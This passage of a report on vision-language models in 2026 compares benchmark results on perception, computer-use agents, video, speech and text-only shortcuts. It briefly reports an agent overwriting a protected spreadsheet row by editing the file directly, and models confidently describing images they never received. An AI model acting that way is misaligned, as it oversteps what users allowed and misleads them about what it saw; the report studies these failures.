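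Part of this contrast comes from the scoring. If a model draws a box of the right size but shifts it sideways by a fraction s of its width, the IoU is (1 − s)/(1 + s), which stays at or above 0.5 until s exceeds one third. A detector can therefore misplace a box by a third of its width and still get full credit, whereas in depth estimation every error counts. Astra's detection score shows that it finds objects reliably, but is much weaker evidence that it could place a robot's gripper on one.

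The largest gap was in pathology, where the model has to outline cell nuclei on a slide of human tissue and identify the type of each. Astra scored 23.8, a specialist 57.1 and people 82.0. The metric averages the accuracy for each type, so rare types count as much as common ones. Rasheed and colleagues observed that models often located a nucleus accurately but misclassified it. On questions about medical images, Astra scored 86.0 and the reference model 81.5, which suggests that a model can know a lot of medicine and still fail to recognise cell types on a slide.

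Vision-language models are also better at discussing satellite images than at finding small objects in them. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 50.0 on reasoning about the images, higher than the reference model's 43.9. The best general-purpose system scored 26.4 on marking a described object, compared with 75.5 for the specialist model.

Restoring a blurred or dark photograph goes beyond a VLM's usual job because the output is a picture. Astra used a separate image generator for this task. In one dark photograph of a bowling alley, it turned four pins into five and altered the text on a banner, while the specialist's version stayed faithful. Astra scored 17.7 decibels and the specialist 30.7. The scale is logarithmic, so the 13-decibel gap corresponds to roughly 20 times the squared error per pixel. The weakness may lie largely in the image generator, which makes this result weaker evidence about Astra's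 perception.

#### How to read the comparisons

Where the paper's text and main table disagree, the figures here are from the table. For example, the human score for finding a described object in an image is 96.0 in the text and 96.2 in the table. In video segmentation, the best system is behind the specialist by 7.9 points in the text and 6.5 in the table. One passage also describes a remaining gap to the specialist in still-image segmentation, but Astra is 4.3 points ahead in the table.

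Beating a reference score sometimes means little. In three-dimensional object detection, Astra's 17.3 narrowly beats the specialist's 16.8, but both scores are low. In finding a described object in a three-dimensional scene, all six systems beat the reference score of 46.5, but that score came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older general-purpose model. Astra scores 73.8 on this task, while people score 95.0. The human scores come from the benchmarks' own publications, so they describe different groups of people tested in different ways. The main table gives no margins of error, so a lead of 0.1 points in text recognition is effectively a tie.

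### Which abilities moved fastest in 2026

The study tested all its systems at one time, but the systems themselves differ in age. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of what changed in six and a half months. A useful measure is the share of the older model's gap to the reference that the newer one closed:

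$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{Astra} - \text{Gemini}}{\text{reference} - \text{Gemini}}$$

On visual logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26.5 points below people and Astra scored 5.9 points below, so Astra closed 78% of the gap. The table applies this calculation to the scores that Rasheed and colleagues report, using the better of the human and specialist scores as the reference.

| Ability | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra | Reference | Share of gap closed |
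|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text recognition | 93.8 | 98.1 | 98.0 (people) | All |
| 2D spatial reasoning | 84.2 | 96.0 | 95.8 (people) | All |
| Object detection | 69.7 | 89.1 | 78.4 (specialist) | All |
| 3D and multiview reasoning | 66.8 | 89.6 | 94.1 (people) | 84% |
| Locating the joints of a human body | 32.0 | 75.2 | 83.6 (specialist) | 84% |
| Visual logic | 60.5 | 81.1 | 87.0 (people) | 78% |
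| Depth estimation (error) | 1.19 | 0.63 | 0.44 (specialist) | 75% |
| Fine-grained discrimination | 69.5 | 86.1 | 96.5 (people) | 61% |
| 3D reconstruction (error) | 1.81 | 1.40 | 0.61 (specialist) | 34% |
| Counting | 78.5 | 82.7 | 94.0 (people) | 27% |
| Visual recognition | 69.6 | 77.0 | 98.9 (people) | 25% |
| Marking objects in satellite images | 11.2 | 26.4 | 75.5 (specialist) | 24% |
| Pathology | 14.1 | 23.8 | 82.0 (people) | 14% |
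| Restoration (decibels) | 17.5 | 17.7 | 30.7 (specialist) | 2% |

Rasheed and colleagues conclude that general-purpose systems are good at interpreting what a picture means but poor at measuring it precisely. That describes performance levels in September well, but the rates of change follow a somewhat different pattern. Astra had closed three quarters of the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the specialist model on depth estimation, which is a measuring task, but only about a quarter of the gap to human performance on counting and recognition, which are ordinary perception.

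The tasks in the slow group have different requirements. Pathology and recognition require knowledge of what particular things look like, which a model probably can't work out by thinking for longer. Reconstruction and restoration require precision across a whole image. Counting fits neither description. Progress on counting may have been slow partly because Gemini 3.1 Pro was already good at it, scoring higher than three of Astra's four other competitors.

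These percentages are rough, partly because the two models come from different companies and some of the difference reflects what each company chose to train for. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rank among the older systems also varied by task. On locating body joints, it scored 32.0 and Kimi K3, released several months later, scored 43.5, but on object detection it was more than 38 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, a model from June. Comparing models from the same company would measure progress more cleanly.

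Extra computation also explains some of the improvement. Rasheed and colleagues found that a higher reasoning setting brought Astra up to the specialist's level in three-dimensional detection, but higher settings could cost up to 13 times as much as the lowest. Other causes of the 2026 gains, including any changes in training, depend on how laboratories built these models. Newer models have also come out since the September scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, at the top of Epoch AI's general index of capabilities.

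### Scientific images and project files

Two benchmarks from November 2026 use tasks that are closer to professional work. Both are new, so they show how well models performed at that point but not how quickly they were improving.

The first benchmark tests whether models can interpret images from scientific research. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ran its own version of a benchmark by Handshake AI and published the results on 6 November in *VIALS-AA* (2026). Each model attempts each of the 161 tasks three times and gets credit for a task only if all three answers are correct, because a scientist can't rely on a result that changes between attempts.

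One task shows a gel used to separate proteins by size. The model has to find the spot labelled 22 and estimate its molecular weight from the scale at the side. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image four times, looked at it again and gave the right answer, 40 to 50 kilodaltons. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the bands, added reference lines and calculated a weight of about 48.7 kilodaltons. Grok 4.7 looked at the image 20 times with various grids and markings and answered 50 to 70. It apparently measured from the printed number 22, which sits slightly above the faint spot it labels. This is a perception error, meaning a wrong answer caused by misreading the image, and repeated checks did not correct it.

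Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 64% and GPT-6 Astra 63%, a difference of two tasks. With 161 tasks, the usual margin of error is more than seven points in each direction, so the ranking at the top is uncertain. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored much lower, at 45%. Kimi and Astra each solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once, so Kimi's lower score came mostly from inconsistency. The two would have scored much closer together on a benchmark that allowed a single attempt.

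The strict scoring also makes VIALS-AA look harder than it would under ordinary rules. Astra scored 63%, so it failed at least once on the other 37% of tasks, but it answered about a third of those correctly on another attempt.

Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), which Google DeepMind built, came out on 10 November. Its 200 private tasks come from ten industries. A model receives files such as architectural drawings, engineering schematics or clinical scans and has to produce finished work such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a marked-up image. The visual files contain information needed to complete the task. The model can run code and search the web, and may take up to 250 turns.

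Experts wrote roughly 70 weighted criteria per task and divided them into basic checks that any model should pass and harder ones meant to separate strong models. The main score is the weighted share of the harder criteria that a model's work meets. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 57%, Gemini 4 Carbon 54% and Claude Opus 5.5 53%. A report could meet most of the criteria and still contain an error that makes it useless, so these figures don't measure the share of jobs a model completed.

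MKA tests much more than vision. A model can read a floor plan correctly and still lose points for a badly organised report. No model scored above 52% on tasks that required a Word document or a text file. The two leading Gemini models did best when the output was an image, although Fable 5.2 led overall. The scores are also uncertain because an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, judged whether each piece of work met the experts' criteria.

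## Progress on computer screens, video and speech

A model can answer a question about a photograph after interpreting it once, but an agent that operates a computer has to interpret a new screenshot after nearly every action, and one misreading can ruin the rest of the task. Video also requires a model to follow movement, and in conversation it has to reply without keeping the listener waiting. Percentage scores on such different tasks are hard to compare. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a July 2025 study by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, instead compared several domains by how long tasks take people.

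### Time horizons across domains

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR had already estimated horizons for software and research tasks, mostly by having people and models attempt the same ones. For other domains it used existing benchmarks with published scores and some indication of how long the tasks take people. It assumed that a model's success rate falls with task length along a logistic curve, which can be written as

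$$p = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-\beta\log_2(h/t)}}$$

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and c is the probability of guessing the right answer. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks, β averaged about 0.6, so doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by 1.8. If guessing is impossible, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete about 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks.

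METR can estimate both h and β when a benchmark publishes separate results for easy, medium and hard tasks. For OSWorld, the computer-use benchmark, it had only overall scores, so it assumed a β of 0.6 and looked for the horizon h that would produce each score. People complete 72.36% of OSWorld tasks, so METR also divided each human time by 0.7236 to account for failed attempts.

In spring 2025, according to Epoch AI, the best OSWorld score was 42.5% and people took a median of about 112 seconds per task, which the adjustment raises to 155. Under the simplifying assumption that every task took exactly 155 seconds, a score of 42.5% would imply a horizon of about 109 seconds. METR's software horizon at the time was around 100 minutes, about 55 times as long.

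METR's own calculation, which used the spread of task lengths, gave a similar result. Time horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes. Those for OSWorld and WebArena, which tests agents on copies of everyday websites, were 40 to 100 times shorter.

Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of the gap. The OSWorld team examined 550 failures and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of them, often after the agent had planned the right steps. But METR points out that this might not explain the short time horizon on WebArena, where agents can read a page's underlying structure as text, so something other than vision probably limited them there.

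#### Similar growth, uncertain numbers

Horizons in the software and reasoning group doubled every two to six months. The computer-use horizons were much shorter but doubled about as fast, so the ratio between the two stayed roughly constant. One plausible reason is that the same language models underlie both kinds of agent, and a better model improves planning in both.

METR estimated slower progress in self-driving, with the horizon of Tesla's driving software doubling about every 20 months. It based this on reports of how far the cars travelled before a driver took over, and noted that Waymo, a competitor, was probably far ahead. Tesla's system is not a VLM, so its slower progress is only loosely relevant here.

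METR calls the result for any single benchmark "fairly noisy" and places more weight on the overall pattern. When it tested the single-score method on its own software tasks, the horizons differed from the original estimates by less than a factor of two, and usually by less than 25%. The OSWorld estimate could be further off because nobody had measured the benchmark's slope, β. A rise from 20% to 40% is 1.6 doublings if β is 0.6, but 3.3 if β is 0.3, so an error in β changes the growth rate as well as the horizon. METR saw this on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, where assuming a β of 0.6 made growth look too fast.

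The choice of benchmarks could also make the growth rates look higher than they are. Tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to train on, and researchers may tend to build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon. OSWorld was one of very few examples of a domain with short horizons, so METR could not tell whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate.

### OSWorld scores pass the human level

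An OSWorld task starts with an instruction and a virtual computer running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. To add page numbers to a document, an agent might look at a screenshot, click the Insert menu, look at the next screenshot and choose the right entry. At the end, a program checks the state of the computer or the saved file, and the agent gets no credit for intermediate steps. The original set has 369 tasks, 101 of which involve more than one application, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026).

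At launch in 2024, the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks. The top score rose to 42.5% by spring 2025 and, after the July 2025 revision, to 72.6% by the end of the year. This was roughly the level of the people in the original study. It was above AI Digest's median forecast but below the more than 85% that Epoch AI had expected. Agents passed 85% by July 2026.

On 1 August 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified, according to a copy of the official results kept by Yutori, a company that builds web agents (*OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, 2026). The top system overall, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, scored 90.2%. Fable 5's result is in a category that allows neither a text list of the items on the screen nor a separate channel for running code. An agent can still open a terminal and type commands, but it has to use screenshots to get there. These restrictions partly address the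 objection that OSWorld scores reflect scripting more than vision.

Models have also become better at finding what to click. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating controls in screenshots of professional software, OpenAI's own figures in *GPT-6 Astra* are 92.7% for the model of that name and 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both without extra tools. These scores suggest that models now have much less trouble aiming the mouse, which was the most common problem in the early OSWorld failures.

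A score above the human level on OSWorld doesn't mean that agents use computers better than people do. The people in the study failed more than a quarter of the tasks, and the tasks are short. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced 305 harder tasks that require 3.45 applications on average, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld. Each has about nine subgoals that the agent must complete in order. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on these tasks and 83.4% on OSWorld. It sometimes completed every subgoal and then took more than 50 irrelevant steps, which a check of the final result alone could miss.

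### OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), released in June, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as those in the original OSWorld. In one task, the agent has to file an expenses claim by reading the rules in a PDF, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges and looking up the employee's details in an old report. A new email may arrive halfway through and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user before submitting.

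Tasks have 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score is the weighted share of checkpoints that the agent satisfies, and full completion requires satisfying all of them. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the paper, fully completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. The completed tasks contribute 20.6 points to that partial score, so the model averaged about 43% on the rest.

Full completion is a strict measure on tasks this long. If an agent had an independent 94% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, it would fully complete only about 19% of tasks. But partial credit can exaggerate how useful the work is, because a claim with one wrong account code may be rejected.

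In September OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0. This can't be compared with Opus 4.8's 20.6%, because it is a partial score on a later release of the benchmark and covers only the tasks that work offline. It matches the best agent's score on the original OSWorld at the end of 2025 only by coincidence.

Steel, whose website tracks agent benchmarks, lists other recent results. The table separates the two measures.

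| System | Tasks | Fully completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | All 108, June release | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | All 108, June release | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Offline subset, August release | Not given | 70.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Offline subset, August release | Not given | 72.6% |
| Simular Sai | Release not given | 28.25% | 73.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August release, with modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |

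The best comparison is between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI tested on the same subset. Astra scored 72.6% in roughly 40 minutes per task, and Sol scored 65.7% in roughly 75. Fable 5.1 fully completed 41.7% of tasks, which suggests a large improvement since June, but Anthropic changed the tasks and grading for that run. Simular, which makes Sai, also reported its own result and helped create the benchmark. An independent series of results would be better evidence, but as of 3 September the official leaderboard had not changed since 25 June, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026).

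#### How much of the difficulty is visual

*OSWorld 2.0* attributes most failures in the June tests to poor tracking of the task. Agents forgot constraints, missed messages, guessed instead of asking and submitted work without checking it. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them. Agents scored lowest on tasks that depended on information that was missing from the instructions or changed during the task.

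The benchmark labels 45 of the 108 tasks as requiring visual and spatial precision, such as rebuilding a metal bracket in design software from an engineering drawing. GPT-5.5's partial score on those tasks was 51.2%, slightly above its overall 49.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.9%, about five points below its overall result. Many tasks have several labels, so these differences don't isolate the effect of vision, but they give little sign that vision was the main obstacle for GPT-5.5.

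GPT-5.5 also avoided much of the visual work by spending 78% of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces. Opus 4.7 divided its effort evenly between those methods and the visible screen. Bypassing the screen could cause mistakes, as when GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected row in a purchasing task by editing the spreadsheet's file directly.

Other failures came from agents seeing the screen only in occasional screenshots. On a travel-booking page, a pop-up kept moving while the agent was deciding what to do. The agent saw the close button correctly, but the button had moved by the time the agent clicked. A person can follow the movement and adjust, but such an agent can't, even if it reads each screenshot perfectly.

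### A rough update of the computer-use gap

METR has not published a newer version of its cross-domain comparison. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updates as it tests new models, mainly covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and refers readers to the earlier study for other domains. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning. Its estimated doubling times range from 246 to 387 days across categories, but they are noisy and don't update METR's figure for computer use.

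Applying METR's formula to the published scores gives a rough estimate of the computer-use horizon. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the revised OSWorld, which implies a horizon of about 17 minutes under the same simplifications as before. It fully completed 20.6% of tasks on OSWorld 2.0, where a typical task takes 1.6 hours, which implies about 20 minutes. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its software chart in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If the software horizon is taken as 16 hours, the computer-use horizon was still about 50 times shorter in mid-2026.

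On these figures, both horizons grew about tenfold in a little over a year, and the ratio between them barely changed. But the close agreement between 17 and 20 minutes is probably partly luck. Both estimates assume a β of 0.6 and equal task lengths, and the software figure comes from the limit of METR's tests of a different model.

The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for these agents. Of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that people could finish in under 30 minutes, only 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard. Some needed quick reactions, and others involved checking a picture or a video. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that horizon trends from software apply only partly to computer use.

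Human completion times also include delays that have little to do with difficulty. In *OS-Omni* (2026), which covers five operating systems, people needed an average of 46 steps for an Android task and 89 for a macOS task. The Android tasks still took longer, at 207 seconds compared with 165, partly because of the time applications took to open and respond.

### Video

The time-horizon method doesn't work well for video. By 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes on the Video-MME benchmark. METR extrapolated from this that the model's score would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. That horizon would be misleading, because a longer video isn't necessarily harder. A person can skip through it, and most questions depend on a few moments.

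METR checked whether irrelevant footage explained why video length had little effect on accuracy. It ran GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which records how much of the video a viewer needs to answer each question. Each doubling of the relevant footage reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the margin of error included zero. High scores on hour-long videos therefore showed that models could find and interpret a few useful moments, but not that they could follow something continuously.

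#### Following furniture parts

*Flat-Pack Bench* (Chetan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested that ability with 602 multiple-choice questions about 50 videos of people assembling IKEA furniture. Some questions ask which parts connect, or in what order, but the largest group is about tracking. The model sees two frames in which the same parts have different number labels, and it has to use the video to match them. Two chair legs may look identical, so the only way to tell them apart is to follow where each one goes.

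People answered 94.2% of all the questions correctly. The best model overall, InternVL3-78B, scored 41.0%, and random guessing would give 26.4%. On tracking alone, people scored 93.8% and GPT-5 scored 25.7%, almost exactly chance. The best model on tracking, a version of Qwen3-VL that reasons before answering, scored 45.5%.

The researchers also removed the video and left only the labelled frames. People's overall accuracy fell to 42.7%, which confirms that the questions depend on the video. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the model they tested most closely, fell only from 40.2% to 31.4%. Its tracking score dropped by more than half, so it did use the video, but it did just as well or better on the other types of question when the video was removed. Renumbering the parts at random lowered its score on questions about order by about five points, which suggests that it had been using the part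 numbers as a shortcut to some correct answers.

Annotators reviewed 200 wrong answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro together with summaries of its reasoning. In 37% of the errors, the model failed to recognise the same object in the labelled picture and the video, and in 32% it lost track of an object as the object or the camera moved. Only 4% of the errors came from faulty logic or misunderstood instructions. A language model sorted the annotators' comments into these categories, and a model's reasoning summary may not describe how it reached its answer. Still, the pattern fits another result in *Flat-Pack Bench*, where asking Qwen2.5-VL-72B to explain its answer step by step slightly lowered its score.

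Specialist software did poorly on these videos too. SAM 2, a model built to outline objects and follow them through video, was given the correct outline of each part to start from. Its later outlines overlapped the true ones with an average IoU of only 0.28, well below the 0.5 that object-detection tests often require. Connecting a vision encoder to a language model therefore can't be the only cause of poor tracking, and using a specialist tool instead wouldn't have solved the problem.

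These results may already be out of date. The newest proprietary model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro from February 2026, scored 32.9%, slightly below the 33.7% of its predecessor Gemini 2.5 Pro. But by September 2026 the best models had improved sharply on Epoch AI's still photographs of furniture and come close to a specialist at outlining objects in video. Neither test requires a model to tell identical parts apart as they move, so it is hard to guess how much, if at all, models have improved on Flat-Pack Bench.

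### Speech

METR's comparison included no speech benchmark. A time horizon would leave out much of what matters in conversation, where a voice assistant has to understand what someone says and reply before the pause becomes awkward.

Many voice systems convert speech to text, pass it to a language model and convert the answer back to speech. This keeps most of the language model's abilities, but the transcript loses tone of voice, and transcription errors carry over into the answer. The delays also add up unless the three stages overlap. A model that takes in sound directly can use tone of voice and skip the transcription, but it needs training on audio.

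A model that must reply quickly has less time to reason. The minutes that GPT-6 Astra spent on each furniture photograph would be too long a pause in conversation. A voice assistant built on the same model would have to reason far less or keep talking while it worked. Its spoken answers could then be worse than its written ones even if it understood every word. A test of how far speech lags behind text would have to give a model the same questions in both forms, with the same time limit.

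## How much of a benchmark score comes from seeing

A model can often answer a visual question correctly without using the picture, so a rising score may reflect better knowledge or better guessing. Software tools that crop or measure an image can also raise a score without improving the model's own perception.

### Right answers without the image

*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples from MMMU, the university exam benchmark. One question shows a cartoon about the Grange and asks which group supported it most strongly. The Grange was a nineteenth-century American farmers' organisation, so a model with that knowledge can choose "Western farmers" without using the cartoon. The other asks for the five stages of a viral infection shown in a figure, and only one option puts the stages in a sensible order. Llama 3 70B, a text-only model, replied that it could not see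 the image and then picked that option.

The questions, or very similar ones, may also have been in a model's training data. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised accuracy significantly, which suggests that models had learned its patterns. In the same paper, a small language model with no vision was trained on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The multimodal models had no such special training, so this result is weak evidence about how well they see, but it shows how well a model can score on a benchmark from the text alone.

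The simplest check is to ask the same questions with the images removed. Suppose a model scores 60% without the images and 80% with them. The share of the remaining points that it recovered is

$$\frac{\text{with image} - \text{without image}}{100 - \text{without image}} = \frac{80 - 60}{100 - 60} = 50\%$$

Seeing the images recovered a net total of at most half of the 40 points that the model could not get from text. Some of the 20-point gain may have come from other differences between the two runs, such as the time allowed for reasoning. The gain is a net figure because images can also mislead the model, which might have gained 25 points and lost five. The calculation also doesn't show how the model, when it had the images, answered the questions it could already answer from text. It may well have looked at the images for those too.

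### Filtering out the text-only questions

Yue and colleagues built MMMU-Pro to make such shortcuts harder. They gave MMMU's questions to four text-only models ten times each and dropped any question that at least three of the models usually got right. They then sampled the remaining questions, raised the number of options from four to ten, and removed questions with little connection to their images, which left 1,730. In a second version, each question appears inside a screenshot or photograph, so the model has to read it from the picture.

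2024 models scored 16.8 to 26.9 points lower on MMMU-Pro than on MMMU. GPT-4o scored 69.1% on the original benchmark, 64.7% on the filtered questions with four options, 54.0% with ten options and 49.7% on the screenshots. Adding options lowered its score more than filtering did. Fewer lucky guesses explain only part of that drop. If GPT-4o had known some answers and guessed the rest at random, the extra options would have lowered its score by about six points, but it fell by 10.7. GPT-4o had probably been ruling out weak options, although the new options may also have made some questions legitimately harder.

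This kind of filter is limited by the models used to run it. Newer language models know more, so they may be able to answer questions that all four of the original models got wrong. The questions have also been public since 2024, so they may now be in developers' training data.

### Images that were never there

Asadi and colleagues tested models on a four-option version of MMMU-Pro without the images. The table compares those results with the scores they report for the same models with images, and the last column applies the formula above.

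| Model | Without images | With images | Share of remaining points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 66% |

Random guessing would give 25%. GPT-5.1 scored 47.9% without images, which is what a model would score if it knew about 31% of the answers and guessed the rest. Across six benchmarks and four models, accuracy without images averaged 70–80% of accuracy with them. Part of that ratio is luck, since random guessing alone would retain a third of GPT-5.1's score with images.

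The two Gemini models also provide some evidence that visual progress is real. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than its predecessor with images and five points lower without them. The same pattern appeared on a medical and a microscopy benchmark. Better guessing from text can't easily explain the gains with images. The lower score without images is harder to interpret, since a model that more often points out that the image is missing would also score lower.

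The shares in the table are approximate. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.2% on the questions that none of the three models could answer without images, almost the same as its 68.0% on the full set, which should have been easier. It may have answered some questions correctly without the image but incorrectly with it, or the 68.0% may come from a run with different settings.

Asadi and colleagues also wrote 200 questions about images that did not exist. On average, the models they tested described visual details, including licence plates and medical findings, with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found rates of 57.3–75.0% among 14 models on a test covering ten domains.

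Researchers often run a no-image control by telling the model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, the model scored lower than when they asked the question as if the image were there. Researchers who tell the model about the missing image can therefore underestimate how much of a score comes from text.

They then removed every question that any of the three models in the table had answered correctly without the image, which left only 25% of MMMU-Pro. Luck also accounts for much of this reduction, because three models guessing independently among four options would remove 58% of the questions. More worryingly, scores on the microscopy benchmark, MicroVQA, fell from 61.5–68.8% on the full set to 15.4–23.2% on the remaining questions, where random guessing among five options would give 20%. The ranking of the models also changed on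 two of the three benchmarks.

How much the image contributes to a score depends heavily on the subject and the design of the test. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) measured gains from the image of between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points across ten domains. Balanced yes-or-no questions remove most of the advantage of guessing. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that on one such set, a LLaVA model scored 94% with the image and 50%, exactly chance, without it. The model still scored 88% with about half of the picture blacked out, so a drop to chance without the image doesn't prove that a question requires close inspection.

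Open-ended questions also help. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) asks models to infer things that a picture or video doesn't show directly, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% normally and 6.6% without the images or videos, while people scored 93.1%. Seeing them gained Astra about half of the points it missed without them, the same share as the imaginary model that scored 80%.

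### The same problem in words and in pictures

Removing an image shows whether the model needed it, but not whether the model had trouble reading it. In *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead replaced each image with a short caption written by another VLM, InternVL3-14B, and tested eight open models on nine benchmarks. In roughly a third of the model-benchmark pairs, the model scored at least as high with the caption as with the image.

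Captions worked less well when the answer depended on shape or position. One picture shows a small yellow cube partly hidden behind another object. The caption described it as apparently "cylindrical or rounded", so the model that read the caption called it a cylinder, while the model that received the picture correctly called it a cube.

On CountBench, which asks how many objects are in a photograph, the average score was 78.6% with the image and 9.5% without it. On MMMU, it was 46.5% with the image and 42.7% without it. One model, InternVL3.5-30B-A3B, scored 45.3% on MMMU with the image, about 48% without it, and about 57% with a caption written by another model. The image contained useful information, but this model did better when it received that information as text.

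A good score with captions means that a general description preserves enough of the picture to answer the question. It doesn't show that the task requires no vision, because InternVL3-14B had to look at the image to write the caption. A better language model alone could raise scores on such a benchmark if the existing encoder already captures what the caption would say.

*SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) makes a closer comparison by using subjects that have standard notations in both text and images. For example, a chess position can be a line of letters and numbers or a picture of the board, and a molecule can be a string of symbols or a structural diagram. The benchmark also covers music and graphs (networks of connected points), and has 3,200 four-option questions in total. Each question has the same answer options in both forms, so any clue in the options is available both times.

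Of the 21 models, GPT-5 had one of the highest scores. It got 80.4% right from text and 63.2% from images. The gap varied greatly by subject:

| GPT-5's accuracy on SEAM | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Chemistry | 91.0% | 75.8% |
| Music | 80.6% | 34.3% |
| Graphs | 79.1% | 68.4% |

GPT-5 gave the same answer to the text and image versions of a question 62.7% of the time. Two unrelated systems with the same accuracies would agree about 53% of the time, so GPT-5's answer often depended on which version it was given.

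SEAM is the most direct measure here of a capability lag between text and vision, but it has limits. Its models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap sizes it reports are out of date. Its text versions can also be hard for models to process, since a tokenizer may split a chemical formula into meaningless pieces. Problems like this may partly explain why images did as well as text in chess. The text and image versions are not perfectly equivalent either. For example, chess notation records whether a player may still castle, which a picture of the board can't always show.

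### When tools do part of the seeing

A model with tools can enlarge part of an image, run a program that measures it or call a specialist model. In *ToolVision* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter model with tools beat a related model four times its size on two tests that involve high-resolution images. On a counting test, its average error fell from 44.7 objects to 11.6. According to the paper, specialist tools partly made up for the model's smaller size.

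*VisualCoding* (2026) kept the model the same and changed the software around it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 43.42% with ordinary tools and 68.57% with reusable programs developed using the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. To someone unaware of the software change, the gain would look like rapid progress in vision.

Guo and colleagues saw similar gains when they ran models in agent software that let the models inspect an image repeatedly. On 388 of the tasks, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3%. But it used about 44,000 reasoning tokens per task, compared with about 2,900 in the main test, so the tools may not explain the whole gain. Across four combinations of model and software, failures caused by a missed visual clue fell from 154 to 110, while failures caused by mistaking objects that overlap in the picture for objects that line up in depth fell only from 102 to 101. Enlarging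 a flat image makes small details easier to see but adds no information about depth.

Some tools contribute little to seeing. In *AgentVista* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro scored 18.18% with no tools, 20.10% with image tools and 27.27% with the full set, which included web search. Image tools alone added about two points of the nine-point gain. Tools also don't help every model. In Scale Labs' *VisualToolBench (VTB)*, removing them lowered GPT-5's performance by 11–14% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 2.7%, so the gap between the two models depends on whether the test allows tools.

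A model's score with tools can also rise because its unaided perception has improved. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested models trained with a crop-and-zoom tool and found that most of the improvement remained when the tool was unavailable. That result covers only one kind of tool, but it shows why researchers need to test models both with and without tools.

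#### The whole system

A user could reasonably object that this distinction doesn't matter. Someone who photographs a restaurant bill wants the right total and has no reason to care whether the model enlarged the image first. People also use magnifying glasses, and doctors consult a patient's history as well as the X-ray. The whole system's score is the right one for choosing a product or forecasting when AI will be able to do a particular job.

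The objection is weaker when the model answers from text alone. Such answers are most likely to be wrong when the picture is unusual, which is often when the user most needs the model to look. If an upload fails, the user may also get a confident description of an image that the model never received. Using tools also takes time. Claude models in Guo and colleagues' test typically took 57 to 72 steps per task, which is too many for a robot that has to react immediately. A forecast for that kind of use has to be based on the score without tools.

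### What a comparison must hold fixed

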